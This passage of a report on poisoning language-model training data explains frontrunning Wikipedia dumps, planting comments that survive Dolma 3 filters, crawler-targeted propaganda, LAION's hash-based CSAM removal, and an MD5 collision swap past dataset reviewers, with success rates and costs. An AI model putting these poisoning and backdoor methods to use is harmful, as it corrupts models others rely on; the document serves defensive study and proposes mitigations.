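The expired-domain trick doesn't work on a snapshot, because every user gets the same stored copy. But an attacker can still use *frontrunning poisoning*, which means making a short-lived malicious edit to a page just before the snapshot is taken, so that the snapshot keeps it.

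Wikipedia is the natural target because anyone can edit it and many language models learn from it. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words on which Google trained BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public corpus. Volunteer editors usually repair vandalism within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random moment will usually fail. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, offers regular snapshots called dumps instead. An attacker who knows when the snapshot program will copy an article needs the edit to last only until then. The snapshot will still contain the edit even if an editor later repairs the live article.

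In 2022, it was easy to predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied. The Wikimedia Foundation began copying English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each snapshot took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order. The foundation published the start time, and the pace hardly changed between snapshots, so an attacker could use an article's copy time in one snapshot to estimate it for the next. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have timed an edit to within an hour of the copy, on average.

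To measure how long editors take to undo an edit, they then collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversions from the editors' comments, and calculated the time since the preceding edit. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. The team thought it unethical to vandalise articles for a measurement, so they made no edits themselves and their results are estimates from public records.

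### Too late or too early

A planted edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the program copies the article, or if an editor reverts it before then. Making the edit earlier reduces the first risk but gives editors more time to revert it.

For article $i$, let $\hat{t}_i$ be the predicted time of copying and $a$ the adjustment the attacker makes to it. The true time is unknown, but the records place it between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. Over the set $D$ of all articles, the share of edits that get into the snapshot is then at least

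$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\right)\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\right)$$

where $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The last term is 1 if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 0 if it doesn't. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 0.065, so an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

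The formula uses two assumptions that are unfavorable to the attacker. It counts any edit that might have come too late as a failure, and it allows editors until the last possible moment to revert the rest. This helps explain why 6.5% is so far below the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The figure was higher than for English in 22 of them. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the attacker's predictions are more accurate. Some of the very low figures are probably weak evidence of safety. A Wikipedia with few edits provides little data for estimating when pages are copied, so the bounds are wide and the formula discounts more of the attack. Developers of multilingual models also rely more heavily on Wikipedia.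 Google trained the multilingual version of BERT only on Wikipedia.

As the team acknowledges, no real attacker would reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast a user can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals. The team also chose the best value of $a$ with hindsight, though they think an attacker could come close by studying older snapshots. But they allowed only one attempt per article, whereas an attacker who cares about a particular article can try again after each reversion.

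Their data may also understate the danger from careful attackers, because only reverted edits have a reversion time. A false sentence in good encyclopedic prose might stay for months, so the attacker wouldn't need to time the edit.

If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and 6.5% of edits get through, the attacker has to deface about 3,800 articles within roughly a day, or about 1,000 in the most exposed language edition. Editors would notice that many edits in either case and might well warn the people who prepare the snapshot. Picking little-watched articles would lower the number needed. Still, frontrunning looks better suited to planting a few false statements than a backdoor. By comparison, an attacker who buys $60 worth of expired domains can supply tens of thousands of images without anybody watching.

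### Shuffling and waiting

Publishing a cryptographic hash of every image would stop split-view poisoning, but people downloading the dataset would also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Hashes wouldn't help against frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the file when the publisher computes the hash. For frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing.

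Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell when an article's turn will come and has to keep the edit alive for the whole run. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. (Half of all reversions come within five minutes, but a slow minority pulls up the average.) If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from an edit at a random time is

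$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{t_n - t_0} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{24}$$

where $\Delta$ is the editors' average delay and $t_n - t_0$ the length of the run. Carlini and colleagues put this at 89.5%. They assume that the attacker doesn't have a supply of fresh accounts with which to restore the edit each time an editor removes it.

This leaves 10.5% of articles exposed. That is more than the 6.5% that the attack reaches with no defence, but the difference comes from how the figures were estimated, not from shuffling making things worse. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of what the attacker achieves, whereas the 89.5% assumes that every edit survives for exactly the average time, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Carlini and colleagues don't say how far shuffling would reduce the 6.5%.

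The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy an article, hold the copy for a day, apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime, and then publish it. Editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Only trusted editors' reversions would count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to undo other people's work.

Waiting seems the better of the two defences, since it works even if the attacker knows the timetable. But both depend on an editor noticing that something is wrong. They do less for rarely visited articles and for languages with few editors, and they do nothing about text that looks fine to a human but is meant to influence a model.

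They also need a site that has editors. Most of the pages in Common Crawl have no volunteers watching them and no earlier version that a checker could treat as good. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They leave the details to future work.

### What has changed since

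The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing, and six now come with hashes of their images, though checking the hashes is optional. Three more large datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, and none provides hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their data was on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting at least 0.01% of each dataset.

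The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw, because it works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. They compared the problem to well-known software bugs that still cause damage because programmers don't always use the perfect remedy that exists. For somebody deciding whether to trust a dataset, the reply is the stronger argument, because a remedy doesn't protect them if the publisher hasn't applied it.

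Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the timing problem before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, lists guaranteed levels of service as the aim. Reliability was a problem at the time. OloffTheMeta (2025), in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*, reported that the combined file of English Wikipedia's articles for September 2025 was 74.9 gigabytes. An engineer suspected that the job had crashed and restarted several times, adding the articles to the existing file each time.

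In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish new exports alongside the old ones and to drop the mid-month snapshot, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The reason given to users was that the new files are more stable. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users to the new exports and describes the old text dumps as deprecated. The new schedule gives an attacker twelve snapshots a year to target instead of twenty-four.

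The new exports are also produced differently, from an internal table that holds the current version of every page. The foundation updates this table daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The system picks up recent edits from a stream of events and repairs gaps in a later step, according to a design note on Wikimedia Phabricator. The timing calculations from 2022 therefore don't apply to the new exports. The attack could become easier if all articles share one cut-off, because an attacker would have to predict only one time rather than one for each article. It could become harder if the cut-off is difficult to predict. In these discussions, the engineers don't propose a random order or a holding period.

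One important file, the pages-articles dump, is still in the old system. It contains the articles without their edit history, and the engineers say they have no plan to remove it. In September 2025 its parts were still divided by ranges of article numbers, as they were in 2022. The old weakness may well remain there, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement, so 6.5% is best read as a figure for 2022.

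Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes new exports that come with a list of SHA-256 hashes, a current standard type. The hashes can't reveal vandalism that was already in an article when it was exported, because they are computed from the vandalised text.

A buyer, however, doesn't have to wait for Wikimedia to adopt the holding period. Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly edit history that marks which revisions editors later reverted. The bank could take a snapshot that is a few months old, look up each article's revision in that history, and drop or replace any that have since been reverted. Editors would then have months instead of a day to catch bad edits, though the check would still miss any they never noticed. The bank would only have to do some extra processing and accept slightly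 older text.

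## Comments on ordinary web pages that survive filtering

An attacker can often put text on a news site or a travel blog by posting a comment, since many pages have a comment section that anybody can write in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often such a comment would end up in a language model's training data. Their attacker has software that fills in web forms, but doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems.

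Comments give an attacker access to far more of the corpus than Wikipedia edits do. The test case was Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its open Olmo 3 models. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and Common Crawl supplies about 97%.

### From the comment box to the corpus

To reach a model, a planted comment needs a page that accepts it. It must also still be there after a program has extracted the text from the page's code, and the page must pass the corpus's filters. Graf and colleagues call their estimate HalfLife and write it as

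$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two they simulated the attack, because posting on real sites could have harmed people. They took stored copies of pages, replaced the readers' comments with their own, and ran the extraction program that Dolma 3's makers use. The planted comments were questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average, and 71.9% of them survived extraction. Of the pages that still had one, 5.5% passed Dolma 3's filters. Together this gives

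$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% (the paper's introduction says 0.15%). If an attacker needs 250 documents in the finished corpus, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, that means trying about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

This makes the attack sound more laborious than it is. Some 183,000 of those pages have no comment section, and the attacker's software would simply move on. The number of comments it has to post is only

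$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

Other simplifications make the attack look easier than it is. The first factor counts every page with comments, but many sites require an account to post. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without one. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that sites may have bot defences that don't show in the page's code. Because the sample included only pages that Common Crawl had already copied, the estimate leaves out the chance that a moderator deletes the comment before the crawler next visits, or that the crawler never comes back.

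An attacker would still have about 15 million pages to post on in a monthly Common Crawl release, if 3.4% of its items have comments and 23% of those let anyone post. A release holds roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

The figure of 250 is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker needs about 8,400 surviving comments and has to post about 210,000 to get them. Graf and colleagues didn't test whether 250 comments can plant a backdoor.

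### What the filters look for

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on Dolma 3, lists what each early filter removes from 252.6 billion raw pages.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of raw pages |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Pages with banned words in the web address, mostly spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
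| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 12.5% |
| Lines | Lines full of numbers or stock phrases such as "items in cart", and pages with nothing else | 2.8% |
| Language | Pages that are probably not in English | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Pages with fewer than five sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% |

About 15% of pages pass all of these filtering rules. None of the rules checks whether a page is true, who wrote it or what it might teach a model. Developers wrote them to remove junk, and a fluent lie in a comment doesn't count as junk. Pages with planted comments passed nearly as often as the average page. The general rules kept 28.8% of them and the language rules kept 40.4% of those, leaving 11.6%.

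The last filter is a *quality classifier*, a small program trained on examples of good and ordinary text. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the ordinary ones were web pages. The classifier measures how much a page resembles the good examples, so its training gives it no basis for marking down a planted question with a neat answer. It passed 47.1% of the pages that reached it. In one simulation, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

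All these filters accept or reject a whole page, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. 7.2% of the pages passed with the readers' original comments and 5.5% passed with the planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues didn't find significant.

Removing duplicates doesn't help much either. Graf and colleagues included a step that removes duplicate documents, and it made no difference to whether planted comments survived. The full Dolma 3 procedure might even help the attacker. When it finds several nearly identical pages, it keeps the most recent one, so a copy with a new comment can replace an older, clean copy of the same article. A later step cuts repeated passages, but only those of 500 bytes or more, and a typical planted comment is less than half that long. Dolma 3 also repeats its best-scoring pages up to seven times in the training mix, along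 with any comments on them.

The 5.5% applies only to this pipeline. *Blu-WERP* (2025), which describes another pipeline, notes that NVIDIA dropped the general rules for pages its classifiers had already selected when it built its Nemotron-CC corpus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses both rules and classifiers but applies no classifier to mathematical pages. Comments could survive more or less often in either pipeline. Companies that keep their pipelines secret may also use crawlers that behave differently.

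### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders. A website normally sends the page with a small program that then fetches the advertisement, but Common Crawl's crawler stores the page without running such programs. Advertisements might otherwise be an even easier way than comments to get text into training data, because anybody can pay to place them on thousands of sites whose owners never see them beforehand.

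Using a crawler that does run scripts hardly changes the result. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most ad slots filled, but 75.9% of the ad units were in frames whose contents belong to another site and don't appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but none of that text came from an advertiser. This protection for training data is a side effect of how advertising networks keep their material separate from the host page.

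The same accident limited a real influence operation. Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other labels. On the network's websites, a script loads the articles after the page opens, and DFRLab found that the Common Crawl copies it checked didn't contain the articles. But the network's paid press releases are plain text, and a large open model from Meta reproduced one almost word for word.

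Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned pages by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. They used the same four kinds of attack as Zhang and colleagues. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages and word-for-word repetition of instructions in 1.0%. In the attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests, 70% of the harmful content survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did. Plain claims that one company's product is better than another's survived 65.3% of the time.

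Rewriting the training data works better against backdoors than against false claims. A backdoor triggered by a meaningless string works only if that string stays intact, and a paraphrase usually drops it, while a false claim keeps its meaning when reworded. It's less clear what would happen if the trigger were an ordinary phrase, such as a company's name, which a good paraphrase should keep. A buyer who relies on rewriting also has to trust the model that does it, since that model has written every sentence in the corpus.

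### What the models learned

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments change a model by training models of five sizes from scratch on Dolma 3 web text. The comments favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the team wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The team then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations.

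| Weights | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | No poison, fine-tuned | 0.001% poison, fine-tuned | 0.1% poison, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
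| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the shift is about 20 points when poison makes up 0.1% of the tokens. At 0.001%, it grows from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. That fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because the largest model was trained on twenty times as much text, and so on twenty times as much poison.

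Fine-tuning removed most of the shift. With 0.1% poison, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, no measurable shift remained in the model with 1.3 billion weights. The differences of two or three points in the lower right of the table may be noise, because each pair of rivals had only 20 test questions.

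Zhang and colleagues, however, found that planted product recommendations persisted through fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Given these conflicting results, a buyer can't assume that fine-tuning will remove a planted preference.

Even 0.001% of the largest model's training text is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many through, and a campaign of that size has a good chance of attracting attention. The resulting bias would be general, with no trigger, so the bank could find it by asking the model about the two companies.

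### Campaigns that target crawlers

At least one real campaign seems to target training data. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

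DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It couldn't test whether a model had learned from them, because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data that ends in December 2023. Instead, it tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening sentence of an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued almost word for word from the article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023.

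The same test found no text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab rightly concludes that a page in Common Crawl isn't necessarily in the training data. But the test only finds text that a model has memorised, so Doppelgänger's pages may still have been in the data.

Filtered corpora contain plenty of state propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) reports 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, a popular filtered corpus. In the multilingual version, 17.8% of all Uyghur pages come from some form of state media. This shows that a quality filter lets professional prose through whatever its purpose. It isn't evidence of a plot against training data, since most of these outlets publish openly for human readers.

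*The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, who has trained language models, reports something similar for NVIDIA's corpus. Domains on his list of Pravda sites supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. But he classed only about 2.68% of the matching documents in Common Crawl as hardcore propaganda. Two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with Pravda in their names, so some of the documents he didn't class as hardcore propaganda may be ordinary journalism.

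Findings conflict on whether any of this changes what chatbots tell people. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found the network's narratives in 33% of chatbot answers, according to Meduza. When Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers think chatbots refer to these sites when reliable sources have written little on a topic, so the chatbots use whatever they find.

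Neither study provides much evidence about training. Chatbots often search the web while they answer, so one that cites a Pravda page may have found it in a search. A company can fix that by blocking the site, whereas removing something a model has learned may take a new training run. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of influence through training. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the study found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual corpora and showed that further pretraining on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. So state media can shift a model, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network has done so.

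Poison Fountain, a protest project that started in January 2026, also tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect data that damages their models. Futurism repeats a claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Press coverage describes the damage only as a possibility.

### What a published pipeline gives away

Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Dolma 3 publish exactly which sources they use and which filters a page has to pass. An attacker can run the same filters and adjust a comment until it gets through. The team tested this by having GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments with false claims and revise them over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived. The revisions didn't significantly increase the comments' survival rate.

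This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, so the wording of one comment makes little difference. The published filters would probably be more useful to an attacker for choosing pages. An attacker who commented only on pages that already pass would need around 350 comments instead of 6,300. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from knowing the filters.

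Keeping a filtering pipeline secret would probably not protect a developer much. According to *FLUX* (2026), pipelines for Common Crawl differ in their details but have a "largely homogeneous" core design, so an attacker can practise on a public pipeline and expect much of what works to carry over to a secret one. Publishing the filters and data also helps defenders, because it allows checks that a bank buying a closed corpus cannot make. Graf and colleagues could estimate the survival rate only because Dolma 3's filters are public, and DFRLab could count Pravda pages only because anyone can search Common Crawl.

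### Taking the comments out

A planted comment is already on the page when the crawler copies it, so checking the snapshot against its hash will not reveal the comment, just as it will not reveal a well-timed Wikipedia edit. Data provenance is only a little more useful if it tracks the source of each page but not of each part of the page. The record will correctly list a respectable newspaper as the page's source, but the comment under the article did not come from the newspaper.

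Graf and colleagues therefore suggest treating comments separately from the article. The extraction program could drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag text that users added in between. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating comments. Changes to WordPress, a common program for running websites, could achieve much of this, because 85.2% of the pages with comments use it.

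Dropping the comments looks like the strongest of these, because nobody has to recognise the poisoned text. It also removes some useful text, such as readers' corrections, and it doesn't work for forums, which consist entirely of comments.

Blocking known propaganda sites is a narrower remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing this for Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network, and its developers believe they were the first to do so. A blocklist covers only sites that somebody has already identified, and material from a blocked site can still get in through a trusted one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda pages as sources.

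The bank's options for data it already has depend on what it kept. Common Crawl stores the original code of each page, so the bank can run a better extraction program over an old snapshot and leave out the comments. If the bank bought only the extracted text, it may no longer be able to tell where an article ends and the comments begin.

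## The LAION hash lists and what a fixed snapshot guarantees

If the bank buys a corpus that somebody has checked, it also has to make sure it trains on the same files the checker saw. Publishers can arrange this with a *hash-pinned snapshot*, a dataset version in which a published cryptographic hash fixes the contents of each item.

To make one, the reviewer hashes each item at the time of the review, and the publisher puts the hashes in a public list. The publisher then hashes the list itself, which gives one short string for the whole dataset. Everyone who downloads the dataset computes all these hashes again. If $x_i$ is the item as reviewed, $x_i'$ the item as downloaded and $H$ the hash function, the buyer keeps the item only if

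$$H(x_i') = H(x_i)$$

Suppose a dataset consists of three short texts, and somebody adds a full stop to the third after the review. SHA-256 turns each text into a 64-character hash, and the table shows the first eight characters of each.

| Text as downloaded | Published hash | Buyer's hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba | 2cf24dba | Keep |
| test | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | Keep |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | d7a8fbb3 | ef537f25 | Reject |

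An attacker who can also edit the published list could replace the third hash with ef537f25 so that all three texts match. But that edit changes the hash of the list itself. To be able to detect a change to any item in the dataset, the buyer only has to get that one hash by a route the attacker doesn't control, such as the contract with the vetter.

A matching hash proves only that the buyer has the same bytes that somebody hashed, not that the bytes are harmless or that anyone has looked at them. A program can hash billions of files that no person has opened.

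The guarantee also depends on what the publisher hashed. Carlini and colleagues point out that LAION-5B at first came with hashes of each image's address and caption, but not of the image itself. Those hashes would still have matched if an attacker had replaced every picture in the dataset.

### Finding 2,236 links without opening them

LAION, the nonprofit that publishes LAION-5B, computed hashes of the images in early 2023. LAION (2024) says it did so in response to research on split-view poisoning, to keep anyone from inserting false images into the dataset. It had assembled the dataset in the summer of 2022, so the hashes record what the image addresses served some months later. If somebody had bought a lapsed domain in between, LAION would have hashed the new owner's images as though they were the originals.

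The hashes also helped Thiel (2023) find links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, he reported 1,008 links that still worked and led to confirmed or likely cases. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, his team mainly used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compare an image's fingerprint with databases of known abuse images, and did not view the abuse images themselves.

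LAION had filtered for such material before releasing the dataset, but the filters missed these links. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day the report came out. LAION said it wanted to make sure the datasets were safe before republishing them (Fortune, 2023).

To clean the index, LAION had to find a few thousand entries among 5.8 billion. Its staff could not lawfully look through the suspect images, and downloading everything again would have meant fetching the illegal files too. But LAION already had a hash for each image, and child protection organisations keep hashes of the illegal images they know about. LAION could therefore compare the two lists and delete the matching entries without opening any links.

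| Who supplied the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches in the table add up to 2,861, but LAION gives a total of 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. The two big lists, with 16.2 million hashes between them, matched at most 1,147 of these links, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's short list. This is probably because Thiel had searched LAION-5B itself, while the organisations had collected their images from all over the web.

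A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so LAION's search would have missed a known image that somebody had resized, as well as any image that no organisation had yet recorded. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images in the original dataset, since many of the links are probably dead by now. That reasoning is sound only for images that match the hash lists.

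LAION released the cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Besides the 2,236 links, LAION removed every entry that its own classifier had scored above 0.95 for indecent content and whose caption contained suspicious words. This rule removed about 65 million entries, and a second version with a lower threshold leaves out about 176 million. Nearly all the matched images had scored above 0.99, so the classifier had flagged them as indecent, but it could not distinguish illegal images from legal pornography, of which the dataset contained a great deal.

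The large number of removed links also solved a problem with recalling the dataset. People who still had the old index needed to know what to delete, but a public list of the 2,236 illegal links would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION instead tells them to delete everything in the old index that is missing from the new one, which hides the few illegal links among tens of millions of harmless ones.

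### What a recall reaches

The hash list made a precise recall possible, even though it was no guarantee of what LAION-5B contained. Likewise, if a researcher finds a poisoned file and publishes its hash, a bank that has kept the hashes of its corpus can check within minutes whether it trained on that file.

LAION could search for illegal images because several organisations had spent years collecting hashes of them. Nobody keeps a comparable list of poisoned documents, so a recall can't begin until somebody finds the first one. An attacker can also make every document slightly different, so that the hash of one doesn't help to find the others.

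Recalling an index also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. 404 Media quotes Thiel saying that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images on their disks, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it. The Stanford Internet Observatory says it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its spread when no central authority hosts the actual data. LAION could only urge people to delete or clean their copies.

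Models trained on the data are even harder to recall. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Stanford had identified an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images, but it stayed on a public repository until the end of August 2024, eight months after the report. The bank would probably also have to retrain its model after deleting a poisoned file from its corpus.

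LAION complains that it heard of the findings from a journalist one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. It argues that researchers should warn a dataset's publisher first, as is normal for security flaws. The delay would matter even more with poisoned data, because anyone who trained on it in the meantime would get a backdoored model.

### Losing two images in three

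Hash-pinning works well if the publisher distributes the actual files, but if the publisher distributes only an index of addresses, it removes a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably harmlessly in nearly every case.

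A buyer who insists on matching hashes therefore loses two-thirds of the dataset after five years. By comparison, $1,000 would have bought an attacker about 2,600 of these images. If the dataset shrank at a steady rate, the loss comes to about 20% a year, since $0.8^5$ is roughly one third. At that rate, a little under half of the images in Re-LAION-5B would still match hashes from early 2023 today. (This is a guess from one dataset, and LAION's images may have changed faster or slower.)

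A *perceptual hash* allows a less strict comparison because it is a fingerprint of what a picture looks like. A simple kind shrinks the picture to a few grey squares and records which are brighter than average, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same fingerprint. The publisher of COYO-700M supplies perceptual hashes with its index. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches that of the original, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that such hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. They are still useful for catching accidental mix-ups.

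The publisher can also download everything again from time to time and issue new hashes. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, guidance from American security agencies and their foreign partners recommends both hash checks and regular re-scraping by a dataset's curators. New hashes restore the lost images, but the publisher needs to review the images again each time. Otherwise it may issue a hash for an attacker's replacement image, which every buyer's check will then accept.

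Published hashes also give no protection if nobody checks downloads against them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, have had hashes for years but have no official download program. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program. For the larger datasets, the team added an optional hash check to the img2dataset download program.

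### What MD5's weakness allows

LAION says its image hashes are MD5 and SHA-1, two older types, whereas Carlini and colleagues report that the LAION datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes. Both may be true if LAION computed several kinds. The type of hash matters because cryptographers consider MD5 broken, and LAION says it relies on MD5 hashes to keep unknown images out of Re-LAION-5B.

Anyone with an ordinary computer can create an MD5 collision, which is a pair of different files with the same MD5 hash. But the attacker has to construct both files together. Nobody knows a practical way to make a file with the same hash as one that somebody else made.

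An attacker who buys a lapsed domain today would need a poisoned picture whose MD5 hash matches the one LAION lists for the former owner's picture. MD5 is strong enough to prevent the attacker from making such a picture.

MD5 is not good enough against an attacker who planned ahead. The attacker could make a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, have the harmless one online when the publisher reviews and hashes the images, and swap in the poisoned one later. The poisoned picture would pass every buyer's check. Because this trick gets past a careful reviewer, the weakness matters most where the review is good. An attacker would hardly have needed it with LAION-5B, because LAION states that its researchers do not inspect individual samples. A poisoned picture that passed the automatic filters could have been included from the start.

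The weakness has little effect on the search for illegal images. A website owner can escape a match with any cryptographic hash by changing one pixel. Making an innocent picture match a known illegal one would again require creating a second file with a given hash, which isn't practical.

SHA-1 has the same kind of flaw, although producing a collision takes far more computation. SHA-256 has no known collisions, so a publisher hashing a dataset for the first time has no good reason to use either of the older types.

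### Deleting from a permanent copy

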